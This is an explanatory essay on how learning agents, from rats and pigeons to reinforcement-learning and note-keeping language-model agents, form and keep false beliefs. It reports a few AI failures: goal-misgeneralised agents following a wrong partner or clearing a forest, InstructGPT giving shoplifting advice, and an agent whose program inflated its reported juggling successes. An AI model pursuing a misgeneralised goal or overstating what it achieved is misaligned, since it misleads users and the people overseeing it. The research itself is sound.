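# How learning agents acquire false beliefs, harmful preferences and poor plans, and how these errors spread

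## What a learning agent starts with and what it must find out

A learning agent acts, registers what follows and changes its later behaviour accordingly. Rats, children, some robots and some game-playing programs are learning agents, as are many systems built on large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to continue a text) that now carry out long tasks on a computer. None of them starts with a complete account of the world, so each builds one from experience, using the part it already has to decide what to try next. This saves a lot of effort, but an early mistake can keep the agent from having the experience that would have corrected it. Agents end up with false beliefs, a liking for things that harm them and clumsy ways of doing what they could do well, and they pass these on to one another.

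### Born competent or born helpless

An agent's exposure to such mistakes depends first on how much it has to learn. In *The Altricial-Precocial Spectrum for Robots*, Sloman and Chappell (2005) looked to animals to address an old dispute about whether a robot needs any initial knowledge or can start with only a powerful learning mechanism. A newly hatched chick looks for food and pecks it, and a newborn deer can find a nipple and run with the herd within hours. Biologists call such species precocial. Altricial species, including humans, hunting mammals and nest-building birds, start out helpless, but some develop far more impressive cognitive skills by adulthood than precocial species do.

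Sloman and Chappell list the conditions that favour a skill ready at birth. Sometimes the animal has no opportunity to learn. A young blackcap flies alone on its first migration, and a cowbird grows up in another species' nest but still needs its own species' "password" call. Sometimes learning is too risky. A salmon that had to find out by trial which fish eat salmon would seldom survive, and a bird that nests on a cliff has to fly properly the first time. Sometimes the animal has too little time to learn, as with the wildebeest calf that must keep up with the herd soon after birth.

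Learning works better than innate behaviour when an animal has many opportunities to learn, mistakes do little harm and there is plenty of time. It also works better in unpredictable environments, because natural selection can only build in responses to what stays the same. Fleeing prey is less predictable than grass, which might explain why predators tend to be altricial and grazers have many precocial skills. If an animal meets conditions that none of its ancestors met, it can only respond by learning individually. But learning requires a lot of energy and parental care. The human brain alone accounts for about 20 per cent of the body's basal energy use, and parents who guard and feed helpless young expose themselves to predators and breed less often.

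The cliff-nesting bird hatches helpless but has an inborn ability to fly, so the spectrum from inborn to learned applies to individual skills rather than whole species. Robot designers face the same choice for each skill. Sloman and Chappell recommend built-in competence with some self-calibration for flight control, where a mistake during learning could be disastrous. A robot that cares for elderly people has to learn, because its tasks vary widely and change over time. Sloman and Chappell present their main claims as conjectures and support them with cases rather than tests, but the trade-off between built-in competence and learning is hard to dispute.

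One conjecture is that the best learners start with a lot built in, and that a human infant inherits little knowledge of particular things but a great deal of machinery for exploring and spotting patterns. *How to build an information gathering and processing system* (Chappell, Demery and colleagues, 2012) illustrates this with an imaginary planetary rover. Nobody can program the rover for everything it might meet on another planet. But without some built-in skills, such as grasping a rock or staying within its safe load, it might wreck itself or never collect a first sample to learn from.

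### What a rat can and cannot learn

Inborn machinery can also prevent an agent from learning whole classes of things. According to Sloman and Chappell, a 1972 experiment by the psychologists Domjan and Wilson found that rats easily learned to connect sickness with the taste of their water and electric shock with a ringing bell, but "could not learn" to connect sickness with a noise or shock with a taste. Simply noticing tastes more than sounds would not explain this result, because taste would then have been the better cue for shock as well.

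"Could not learn" is a little too strong. In *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, Domjan (2015) notes that other researchers later got rats to associate taste with shock, though under very different conditions. The bias itself has still appeared in some demanding tests. Shock might simply make rats jumpy about lights and noises for a while, and illness might make them wary of new tastes, without the rats learning any association. To test this, Miller and Domjan (1981) paired a flash of light or a taste once with either shock or illness, then gave each of these rats the other punishment the next day, so that all of them had suffered both. On the sixth day, the rats avoided the light only if shock had followed it and the taste only if illness had.

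Rats can show the same pattern without a lifetime of meals to teach them that food causes sickness and noises do not. Gemberling and Domjan found it in one-day-old pups, using the feel of cardboard in place of sights and sounds.

Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full effect, five of them from his own group. Larsen and Hyde (1977) provide an outside check on the sickness half of it. In *A comparison of learned aversions to gustatory and exteroceptive cues in rats*, they gave 24 rats 20 daily drinking sessions and made them ill on half of the days. A salty or sweet taste signalled the sick days for some rats, and a clicking sound signalled them for others. The taste groups quickly learned to drink less on those days. The clicker groups showed "not even the slightest hint of an effect", although the sound predicted the poison perfectly. Larsen and Hyde acknowledge that these rats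 might have learned eventually.

Those rats encountered the evidence repeatedly but could not learn from it. An agent can correct an error only with evidence that its learning machinery can use. Such limits are usually helpful, since a sick rat need not suspect every sound it heard that morning, and designers can impose them on purpose as a safeguard. But the limits rest on assumptions about how the world usually works, and the rat cannot tell when those assumptions are wrong.

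### The learning loop

Whatever an agent starts with, it learns by acting, observing what happens, updating its estimates and acting again. The terms for describing this process come from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies learning by trial and error. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Reward* is a signal, such as food for a rat or points for a game-playing program, and learning adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase it. *Value* is the total future reward the agent expects from a situation or an action, usually with later reward counted for less. A dull stretch of road can have high value if it leads to a place where the agent expects reward.

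An agent needs values to make good choices. It receives reward directly, but it has to estimate value and keep revising the estimate. It does this using the *prediction error*, the difference between what it expected and what it got. Neuroscientists also use this quantity to interpret the activity of dopamine cells.

A learning agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes, so it needs *exploration*, which means trying an option to learn about it even though another currently looks better. When chance affects the outcome, one try is not enough to judge an option. An agent that explores gives up reward now for knowledge that may not bring more reward later, and there is no general rule for how much to explore.

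The simplest rule for updating a value fits on one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s is the situation the agent was in, s′ is the one it has moved to, and r is the reward it received on the way. V(s) is its current estimate of the value of s. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later reward. The expression inside the square brackets is the prediction error, and the step size α, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error the agent corrects in a single update.

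Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* has an example that lends itself to working a step by hand. A driver leaves the highway and expects to need 15 more minutes to get home. Ten minutes later the driver is crawling along behind a truck and expects another 10. Let "value" be the expected minutes to go and r the minutes that have passed. (Minutes are a cost, but the arithmetic works the same way as long as the driver only predicts and does not choose.) With γ = 1 and α = ½, the estimate for the highway exit becomes

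15 + ½[10 + 10 − 15] = 17.5 minutes.

The driver has learned something before reaching home, but waiting for the outcome would have produced a different estimate. The trip from the exit took 23 minutes, 8 more than predicted, and correcting for half of that error would have raised the estimate to 19. The early update used an error of only 5 minutes because it relied on the driver's expectation of 10 minutes behind the truck, which turned out to be 13. If the driver keeps taking that road, the estimate for the stretch behind the truck will rise, and on later trips the estimate at the highway exit will rise too.

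Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard result on when such repairs work. The estimates converge on the correct values, under suitable conditions, if the policy stays fixed and the agent keeps a separate table entry for every situation. If a neural network produces the estimates, they can diverge from the correct values, though they usually don't. The rule treats r + γV(s′) as a fixed target, but V(s′) comes from the same network, so adjusting one estimate can move the target too. People would most like a guarantee of convergence for agents in complex worlds, but those agents meet far more situations than any table could list.

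### Three senses of bootstrapping

An update that relies on another estimate is one form of bootstrapping. *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) traces the word to the phrase about pulling oneself up by one's bootstraps. Computer engineers borrowed it for the start-up routine in which a small program loads a larger one. Researchers on learning use it in three ways that are easy to confuse.

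In the study of development, bootstrapping means starting small and building new abilities on earlier ones. Sloman and Chappell describe young animals that play without any immediate reward, store reusable "chunks" of know-how and combine them, so that picking something up and moving something to the mouth become a single act. They also mention a small program, based on an idea of Oliver Selfridge's, that searches for solutions to a hard task and at first gives up. As it stores useful sequences from other problems and reuses them as single moves, a search of the same length can reach longer solutions, and the program can suddenly solve a class of fairly difficult counting problems. This works if somebody has given it the right problems to practice on. Presumably the wrong ones would leave it with chunks that don't help with the hard task.

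In value learning, "bootstrapping" has a narrower meaning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, uses it for updating value estimates from other learned estimates without waiting for complete returns, as the driver did at the truck. An agent can do this however much it knew at the start.

The third use covers an agent that learns from its own outputs or notes. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes Eko, a language-model agent that receives an environment but no tasks, demonstrations or rewards from outside, and learns by writing notes to itself. One question the paper lists for any such agent is how to avoid entrenching false beliefs once they are written down. This is a risk because a note need not contain new information from the world, whereas the value rule includes some, r, at every step. When an agent summarises its own summary, a claim can come to look more settled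 each time even though the agent has learned nothing new.

### How a language-model agent learns after release

Notes matter because most language-model agents have no other way to learn on the job. A model's knowledge is stored in its *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers set during training. Developers can change the weights by retraining the model on new data, but *Memento-Skills* (2026) says that because continual retraining is costly and complex, most agents run on models whose weights stay fixed. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) also points out that every way of changing even a single outdated fact in the weights, such as who leads a country, risks side effects on the model's other abilities.

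The alternative is *agent memory*, notes that the agent writes and later reads. *Memento-Skills* describes a loop in which the agent retrieves a relevant skill from memory, uses it on the task, and revises it based on the feedback, while the weights stay frozen. These weights are roughly equivalent to what a wildebeest calf inherits.

Learning from stored memory can work well. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent received verdicts on its work and corrections afterwards, and stored what it learned. With the model Mistral Large, it succeeded on single trials 2.6 times as often as a baseline that could only look things up in a fixed store, and memory helped it solve 22 of 84 previously unsolved tasks. That feedback came from outside the agent, and Eko may not get such feedback on its notes. Memory is also easy to inspect and repair, since deleting one of Eko's written techniques removes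 the skill.

But someone or something still has to edit an editable memory. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an unmanaged store becomes polluted as it grows and returns irrelevant entries, and that old lessons can harm performance when the tasks change. Even a sound note can do harm when applied to the wrong task, so *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) measures how a revised skill affects other families of tasks as well as the one that prompted the revision.

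### Where an error can enter

A learning agent can go wrong in four ways, and all of them could affect the driver on the way home. After one bad Friday, the driver may form a false *belief*, such as that the highway always jams on Fridays. The driver's *preferences* can go wrong even if every observation is accurate. Running the amber light saves a minute each evening, and the crash that would outweigh all those minutes has not happened yet, so the habit grows. The driver's *plan* may be poor, such as taking a familiar route for years when there is a shorter one two streets away. The driver may also *take over an error from others*, by trusting a colleague's tip or by following the cars in front, whose drivers may be following someone too.

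## How false rules are learned from limited experience

A driver who decides after one bad Friday that the highway always jams on Fridays has made a *false generalisation*, a rule that fits past experience but fails in other situations. Every learner has to generalise, because no situation repeats exactly. But limited experience fits many rules, most of them wrong. The agent may mistake a coincidence for a cause. It may also choose, from several rules that fit its experience equally well, one that stops working when conditions change.

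### Pigeons fed by a clock

In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner published the best-known experiment on coincidence, *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, in which hungry pigeons received food regardless of what they did. He kept the birds at 75 per cent of their well-fed weight and put them in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds at a time, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned counter-clockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side, and one made pecking movements towards the floor without touching it.

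Skinner thought the cause was obvious. A bird tends to repeat whatever it happens to be doing when the food hopper appears. If the next feeding comes soon enough, the bird will probably be making the same movement, which strengthens the habit further. On this account, the bird's own behavior produces the misleading evidence. If a pigeon goes from turning a tenth of the time to turning half the time, the share of feedings that arrive while it is turning also rises from about a tenth to about half. Turning never brings food, but to learn this the bird would have to stop turning for a while and find that food still arrives.

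Such a habit could last a long time. One bird, fed once a minute, developed a hop from its right foot to its left. After Skinner stopped the feedings, it hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost stopped. The hop returned when the feedings resumed. Skinner withheld food until the hopping faded again, then restarted the feedings. This time the bird began walking about the cage and did not return to hopping. Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck.

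### What the pigeons may have learned instead

Skinner's account predicts that the movement most often under way when food arrives will become dominant. Staddon and Simmelhag tested this in *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) by recording what pigeons did in each second between feedings. Four pigeons received food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to log sixteen kinds of behaviour.

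The behaviour fell into two groups. Soon after eating, when no more food was due, the birds circled, flapped their wings or moved along the wall, and each bird had its own repertoire. Staddon and Simmelhag called these *interim activities*. As the next feeding approached, the birds switched to a *terminal response* that usually continued until the food came. All four birds eventually settled on pecking at the wall that held the food opening.

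The way the pigeons came to peck is hard to reconcile with Skinner's account. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly held their heads in the food opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. On Skinner's account, that coincidence should have strengthened the behavior, but pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions without having pecked in any earlier session. Pigeons peck at food, so Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that in most cases the birds had come to treat the approach of feeding time as they would treat food.

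The birds had also learned the irregular schedule fairly well. It had no gaps between 13 and 21 seconds long, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds had at least eight more to wait. Two birds pecked a little less during part of that time, and one of them briefly went back to circling. This behavior looks more like accurate prediction than superstition.

Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that Skinner had sometimes recorded interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response. But their explanation doesn't cover Skinner's hopping bird, which started hopping 10 to 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next feeding. Its hop was a terminal response other than pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag acknowledged that other laboratories had also seen persistent habits that did not involve pecking. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) still listed accidental reinforcement and the food-like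 response as the two predominant explanations. Skinner stood by his observation in the later book *Upon Further Reflection* and wrote that he had repeated it many times, often as a lecture demonstration, but repeating the observation does not establish what caused the behavior.

Pigeons can also tell their own effects from chance. Inside Science describes a 1977 study by Peter Killeen in which pigeons judged whether an outcome depended on their own action as well as humans did. They may still get this wrong when they have too little evidence. Skinner's experiment clearly illustrates how coincidence could produce a false rule, but it is much weaker as evidence that most of his birds learned one that way.

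People can lose superstitious habits too. In the experiment reported in *Behavior and illusions*, these habits did not last in people who worked alone, though the sessions were fairly short.

### When a false alarm is cheap

A learner could avoid most coincidences by demanding a great deal of evidence before acting on a pattern. It would then miss real patterns while it waited. Foster and Kokko (2008), in *The evolution of superstitious and superstition-like behaviour*, asked when natural selection should favour treating one event as a sign of another. In its simplest form, their condition is

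p × b > c

Here p is the probability that the second event follows the first, b is the benefit of responding when it does, and c is the loss from responding. Suppose a mouse hears a rustle in the grass. If it hides, it loses 1 unit of feeding, but if a cat made the rustle, hiding saves it 100 units. The mouse should hide whenever the chance of a cat is above 1 in 100. If a cat causes one rustle in 20, a mouse that always hides will be wrong 19 times out of 20. Over those 20 rustles it loses 20 units and saves 100, so it ends up 80 units ahead of a mouse that never hides.

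Foster and Kokko extend the argument from real dangers to events that have no connection at all, by supposing that an animal cannot work out a separate probability for every pair of events. Suppose the mouse also hears 20 rustles in the treetops, which never come from a cat, and cannot tell them from the other 20. If it hides from all 40, it loses 40 units but still saves 100. Telling the sounds apart would gain it another 20, but if learning to do so uses up more than that, the mouse does better to keep hiding from rustles in the treetops.

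The argument explains a readiness to act, which is not quite the same as a false belief. The mouse could hide from every rustle and still estimate correctly that only one in 40 comes from a cat. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) separated the two with a model and a behavioural experiment. Both supported the idea that when one kind of error is worse than another, people make more of the less serious kind to avoid the worse one. In the model, a built-in bias could also distort beliefs, but unless the bias was strong, beliefs often still evolved in the correct direction. An animal that flees when there is no threat has therefore not necessarily learned a false rule.

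The advantage of seeing causes everywhere also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. *Individuals Who Believe in the Paranormal Expose Themselves to Biased Information*, a study of causal illusions in people, notes that mistaking a branch for a snake wastes only a little energy, but that this advantage can shrink or reverse in other settings. A patient who trusts a useless remedy and skips one that works loses far more than someone who runs from a branch.

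### Rules that agree until conditions change

A learner can also go wrong when no coincidence misleads it and all its feedback is correct. The clearest case in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world. The correct order changed each round. The agent received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot sometimes visited the spheres in the correct order. The agent learned to follow the partner, and to remember the order after the partner disappeared partway through a round.

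Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed it anyway, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could observe its rewards, so in principle it had the information it needed to notice the mistake. But it had always trained with a reliable partner, so following the partner had produced much the same behaviour as visiting the spheres in the right order. It had never learned to abandon a partner when penalties mounted.

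Two different settings of the same neural network's weights can both score well in training but behave differently elsewhere. Which one the network learns depends partly on chance, such as its random starting weights, and partly on its *inductive biases*, the built-in leanings that make some rules easier to learn than others. The rat's readiness to blame sickness on taste is one such bias.

*Goal misgeneralisation* is a special case of this. Shah and colleagues use the term when a system keeps the abilities it would need for the intended goal but, in a new situation, fails to pursue that goal and behaves consistently with another one. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it had an ordinary breakdown and got stuck near the top of the map. The agent that followed the anti-expert navigated its obstacle-filled world skilfully, which is why it lowered its own score so much. Their definition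 concerns only behaviour and does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything.

An agent can also learn a false rule without a misleading partner. In a simple grid game, an agent earned reward for collecting apples and lost reward when monsters caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters on contact but earned no reward. Shah and colleagues trained one agent on rounds of 25 steps, when monsters were almost always present, and tested it on rounds of 200. Once the monsters were gone, it kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained on 100-step rounds, which included stretches without monsters, did not have this problem.

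A language model made a similar mistake after only ten examples. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, to evaluate arithmetic expressions and ask the user for any unknown values. Every example contained exactly two unknowns. The model handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it first asked "What's 6?" It behaved as if it had to ask at least one question before answering. This false rule only wasted the user's time, but developers have also seen narrow training change a model's behavior far more broadly.

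An agent's own actions can also bring about the change that shows its rule is false, sometimes too late for the agent to recover. In another grid world, an agent learned continuously, with no resets, and earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. At first it was so bad at chopping that improving always earned it more reward, so its experience fitted "chop as fast as possible" just as well as "chop sustainably". Once it became good at chopping, it cleared the forest in most copies of the world and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct and could never recover.

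Langosco and colleagues had earlier shown an agent learning a false rule in CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin sat at the right-hand end of every training level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Shah and colleagues later found that more varied training levels prevented this.

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine described a related failure in programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the recorded driver's behaviour very well, but it is useless once the program is driving, because the light comes on only after somebody has braked. A program that can't see the dashboard has to find a better cue, such as a pedestrian ahead, so extra information can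 make the learner worse. De Haan and colleagues proposed letting the program act for itself or question the expert, since it could not tell cause from effect using the recordings alone.

In all these cases, somebody could in principle give the learner experience that distinguishes between the rival rules, but it is hard to know which experience would do so. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that always booked restaurants for Alice's dinners with friends before the COVID-19 pandemic, and keeps doing so during it, when she would rather make a video call. Nobody training the assistant in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic. Many conditions always stay fixed throughout training, and any of them could keep the learner from discovering that a rule is false.

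Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to show this effect, so it is harder to say how often it happens outside the laboratory. Their one possible case from a widely used language model is ambiguous. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Its training may have included mostly innocent questions, from which it learned to answer any question informatively. But OpenAI had told the people rating its answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded this kind of reply. If so, the mistake was in the feedback, and the model had learned from it correctly.

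### Thirteen agents on an island

False rules are unusually easy to study in language-model agents that keep notes, because researchers can read the rules in the notes. *Is this machine playing?* describes how researchers at MIT put thirteen copies of Eko on a simulated island. All the copies ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and started from the same position with the same instructions. The island had platforms of different heights, the tallest called the Spire, along with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents received text descriptions of the island and could move, jump, stop, and pick up, place or throw things.

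Each agent spent thirty hours on the island. Every hour, the researchers restored the island to its original state and cleared the agent's working context, so only the agent's saved files carried over. One file recorded events, and a second held general knowledge and techniques. The agent received all of the second file at the start of each session. The agents stacked towers, drew patterns, bowled with the rock and ran small experiments.

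The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared the results with those of thirteen new agents whose memory files contained only the opening instructions.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
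| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing a platform | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores overall, but two agents reached only 4 blocks | Every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

The model's weights were identical in both groups, so the differences came from the notes. Experience helped a great deal on three of the four tasks. It gave no general advantage on the fourth, perhaps because an hour is long enough to learn how to stack blocks. Two of the experienced agents did worse on that task than every novice.

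In *Is this machine playing?*, Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders in its group. It had enough blocks, because its notes explained how to make new ones by throwing the rock hard. But the notes also falsely stated that the command for placing a block could not stack blocks reliably, and that towers should be built by throwing. The researchers erased every mention of this belief from a copy of the agent's memory, then ran the original and the edited copy five times on each task. The edited copy scored significantly higher on the tallest tower. The project's website calls the belief a "false superstition" and reports that it reduced the agent's tower count by an order of magnitude. All the runs tested a single agent's history, so they cannot show how often such notes arise.

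A novice agent's transcript suggests how an agent might come to believe that placing blocks is unreliable. The novice's first attempt to place a block failed because the agent was standing on the spot. Later it placed a block beside the tower instead of on top, and worked out that it had to enter the height precisely. These early failures fit the rule that placing is unreliable just as well as the rule that placing needs the right coordinates. An agent that decides placing is unreliable will place fewer blocks, so it will have fewer chances to discover that the coordinates matter.

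Agent 9 made a similar mistake but corrected it. It had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed. In a later session it came across this assumption, tried again at a greater height, and the rock stayed in place. The agent then used the rock as a step, stacked blocks on it and jumped for the Spire. Its earlier attempt had failed because of the height, but the agent had concluded that the rock could not be placed at all. Nothing in its routine required it to recheck the claim, and without that chance attempt the note might have lasted all thirty hours.

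Poor performance did not always come from a false note. Agent 12 never recorded the combination of jumping and moving that gets an agent onto a platform, and it never got onto one during its thirty hours or in the tests. It spent most of its time laying out patterns on the ground. Deleting notes could not have taught it the missing technique.

A true note can also make an agent perform worse. Six agents had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher than one thrown from the ground. When the researchers deleted this technique from Agent 1's memory, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of 60 seconds. But it got more objects onto the Spire in the task that counted them, apparently because it went back to placing them, which was slower but more reliable. The agent seems to have applied its note about throwing too widely.

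Agents also misread their successes. Agent 10 wanted to juggle two blocks and wrote a program that reported ten perfect rounds out of ten. It recorded that both blocks had stayed in the air throughout, and built a monument to mark it. Later it tried fifty rounds, and the program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds, though a single throw took about 2.6 seconds to go up and come back down. The agent noticed the contradiction and worked out that, after the first real catches, it had mostly been grabbing each block again before it had gone anywhere. A successful pickup looked the same in both cases. The ten-round test had not exposed the error, but the fifty-round test did, and the agent cancelled its record.

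Agents formed false explanations even when they ran experiments. One agent concluded that the ring flew farther than other objects because its stable shape gave it an aerodynamic advantage. The simulator does not model aerodynamics, and the agent's measurements were not comparable.

The researchers tried to prevent these errors with instructions in the knowledge file, which told each agent to separate what it had verified from what it only suspected, and to rewrite any belief as soon as it was disproven. But the agents rarely deleted what they had written, and the instruction to rewrite disproven beliefs could not help Agent 7 while it kept throwing its blocks. Some agents recorded no false beliefs, and those that did recorded different ones, so the errors seem to have come from each agent's own history rather than from the island or the model alone.

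## Why a learner can keep a false belief

Some false beliefs persist even as the agent gathers experience because they are *self-confirming*, which means that they lead the agent to act in ways that never expose it to the evidence against them. Eko's Agent 7 held such a belief about placing blocks.

### Why good options stay underrated

Suppose someone new to town eats once at each of two equally good restaurants. By chance, one meal is unusually good and the other unusually bad. The diner goes back to the restaurant that served the good meal and, over a few visits, lowers their opinion of it as they find that it is ordinary. They never go back to the other restaurant, so their low opinion of it never changes.

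Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* describes the general mechanism. A learner that pursues the options it rates highly and avoids those it rates poorly will correct its overestimates but not its underestimates. Researchers call this the *hot stove effect*, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but won't sit on a cold one either.

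Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the effect to explain why people and organisations so often seem averse to risk and resistant to change. They showed that a learner with no dislike of risk can show the same pattern, usually attributed to a trait of the person or the culture, simply by repeating whatever has succeeded.

Denrell later extended the theory to learners that still choose an option they think inferior, but less often. If the diner visits the underrated restaurant once a year and the overrated one every week, the overestimate will disappear much sooner than the underestimate.

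Overestimates can persist too. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, a 2019 review of how animals cope with rapid changes caused by humans, discusses why animals may fail to learn to approach good things or to avoid harmful ones. An animal that eats deadly bait, for instance, dies before it can learn to avoid it.

### A greedy learner and a better option

In a simple example, a learner has a safe option that it knows succeeds half the time and a new option that, unknown to it, succeeds 70 per cent of the time. It is a *greedy learner*, which always takes the option it currently thinks best. It tries the new option first and keeps to it while its observed success rate is at least one half. If the rate drops below one half, the learner switches to the safe option for good, because the safe option's results can't change its estimate of the new one.

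The learner therefore quits as soon as its failures outnumber its successes. Its lead, successes minus failures, starts at 0, and it quits when the lead reaches −1. Each try raises the lead by 1 with probability 0.7 or lowers it by 1 with probability 0.3. Let h be the probability that the lead ever falls 1 below its current level. Because these probabilities are the same on every try, h is the same at every level.

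With probability 0.3 the next try fails, and the lead has already fallen one step. With probability 0.7 it succeeds, and the lead now has to fall two steps, each with probability h. So

h = 0.3 + 0.7h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7. The lead grows by 0.4 per try on average, so some learners build up a lead they never lose. This rules out h = 1, which would mean that every learner eventually quits. So h is 0.3/0.7, and about 43 per cent of greedy learners abandon the better option for good.

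Most of them abandon the new option immediately, since 30 of those 43 percentage points come from learners whose first try fails. All of them have counted their results correctly. If learners had to try the new option ten times before judging it, the share that ever abandoned it would fall to about 11 per cent.

If the new option is worse than the safe one and succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, the equation becomes h = 0.7 + 0.3h², and the only solution that can be a probability is 1. Every learner quits, after 2.5 tries on average. A learner loses only a few tries by overrating a bad option, but it can miss out on a better success rate for the rest of its life if it underrates a good one.

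By the same calculation, a greedy learner can appear to dislike risk. If the safe option always pays 1 and the new one pays either 2 or nothing, with equal chances, then h = 0.5 + 0.5h², so h is again 1. Every greedy learner ends up with the safe option, although both options pay the same on average.

*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) gives a general condition for this kind of failure. A *bandit* problem is a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs the learner doesn't know. A *decoy* is a false account of those payoffs that makes an inferior option look best but states that option's payoff correctly. In the example, "the new option succeeds 40 per cent of the time" is a decoy because it makes the safe option look best, and the safe option succeeds half the time whether or not the claim is true. Whenever a decoy exists, there is some chance that a greedy learner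 will choose the inferior option in every round after its initial samples.

An inferior option is not a decoy if knowing its true payoff is enough to show that it is inferior. If the learner knew that the two success rates added up to 120 per cent, it could infer from the safe option's 50 per cent that the new one succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The 43 per cent chance of getting stuck applies only to this example, and the chance can be quite low in other cases.

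### When stopping early is rational

A learner that explores will do better, but even the best possible explorer can keep a false belief. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild considered a shop that doesn't know which of two prices earns more. The shop experiments optimally, weighing what it can learn from each sale against the money it might lose. It still has some chance of settling on the worse price forever.

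This happens because the shop values later profits less than present ones, so at some point another experiment is no longer worth the profit it gives up. Suppose the learner in the earlier example values a success in the next round at 0.9 of a success now, one in the round after that at 0.81, and so on. After some bad results, it thinks there is a 99 per cent chance that the new option succeeds 40 per cent of the time and a 1 per cent chance that it succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Trying it again would sacrifice almost 0.1 of a success on average.

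That one try would not be worth making even if it were certain to reveal which option is better. If the learner found that the new option was better, it would gain 0.2 successes in every later round, which is worth 0.2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 1.8 successes now. The chance of this is 1 per cent, so the expected gain is 0.018 successes. The learner should therefore stop, even though there is a 1 per cent chance that it is giving up the better option.

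So a lasting false belief doesn't prove that the learner reasoned badly. Turning down an opportunity can also make later decisions harder. In *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (2007), Meyer and Zwiebel model a person or organisation that faces a series of related opportunities. Each one it accepts gives it more precise information for judging the next, but after a single rejection its information is only as precise as it was at the start.

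### Learning traps without bad luck

All the greedy learners that gave up the better option had bad luck. Rich and Gureckis noted in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015) that researchers had generally thought of the hot stove effect as a result of bad luck. Rich and Gureckis then studied *learning traps* more broadly in *The limits of learning* (2018). Learning traps are stable false beliefs that form even with extensive experience, and the paper describes one that can form without bad luck.

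In the experiment summarised in discussion slides from the Becker Friedman Institute (2025), participants repeatedly decide whether to open a package. They get 0 points if they leave it closed. If they open it, they lose 1 point if it is both blue and square, and gain 1 point otherwise. The same kind of package always gives the same result.

Suppose packages are red or blue and square or round. Opening a blue square package loses a point, and opening any other gains one. Someone who opens a blue square package may conclude that all blue packages are bad and open only red ones from then on. Every red package gains a point, so there seems to be no reason to change. But the person never opens a blue round package, which would also gain a point, and so never learns that shape matters. If all four combinations are equally common, avoiding blue packages gains an average of half a point per package,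 counting those skipped. That is the same as opening every package, while avoiding only blue square ones gains three-quarters of a point.

Some participants saw the result only when they opened a package, and most of their choices fitted a rule based on one of two features. Others saw the result for every package, and most of their choices fitted the correct rule, which used both features. People could evidently learn the correct rule when they had the evidence, so the first group's error came from the results they missed by leaving packages closed.

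The reason people don't test more packages is less clear. According to the slides, most of the economic literature emphasises that experiments are costly, so people go without the data. The slides also suggest another explanation, that people stop attending to shape and therefore see nothing worth testing. Both explanations are consistent with the effect of feedback. The difference matters for anyone trying to help, because making experiments cheaper won't do much for a person who doesn't think there is anything to find out.

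### Children explore more than adults

If people fall into such traps by avoiding things, those who avoid less should learn more. Liquin and Gopnik's *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* (2022) compares children with adults on a task with a learning trap. Participants who maximised immediate reward and avoided losses could draw the wrong conclusion about how the task worked, while exploring could teach them more but lead to greater losses. In three studies, preschoolers and children in the early school years explored more than adults and learned the task's true structure better.

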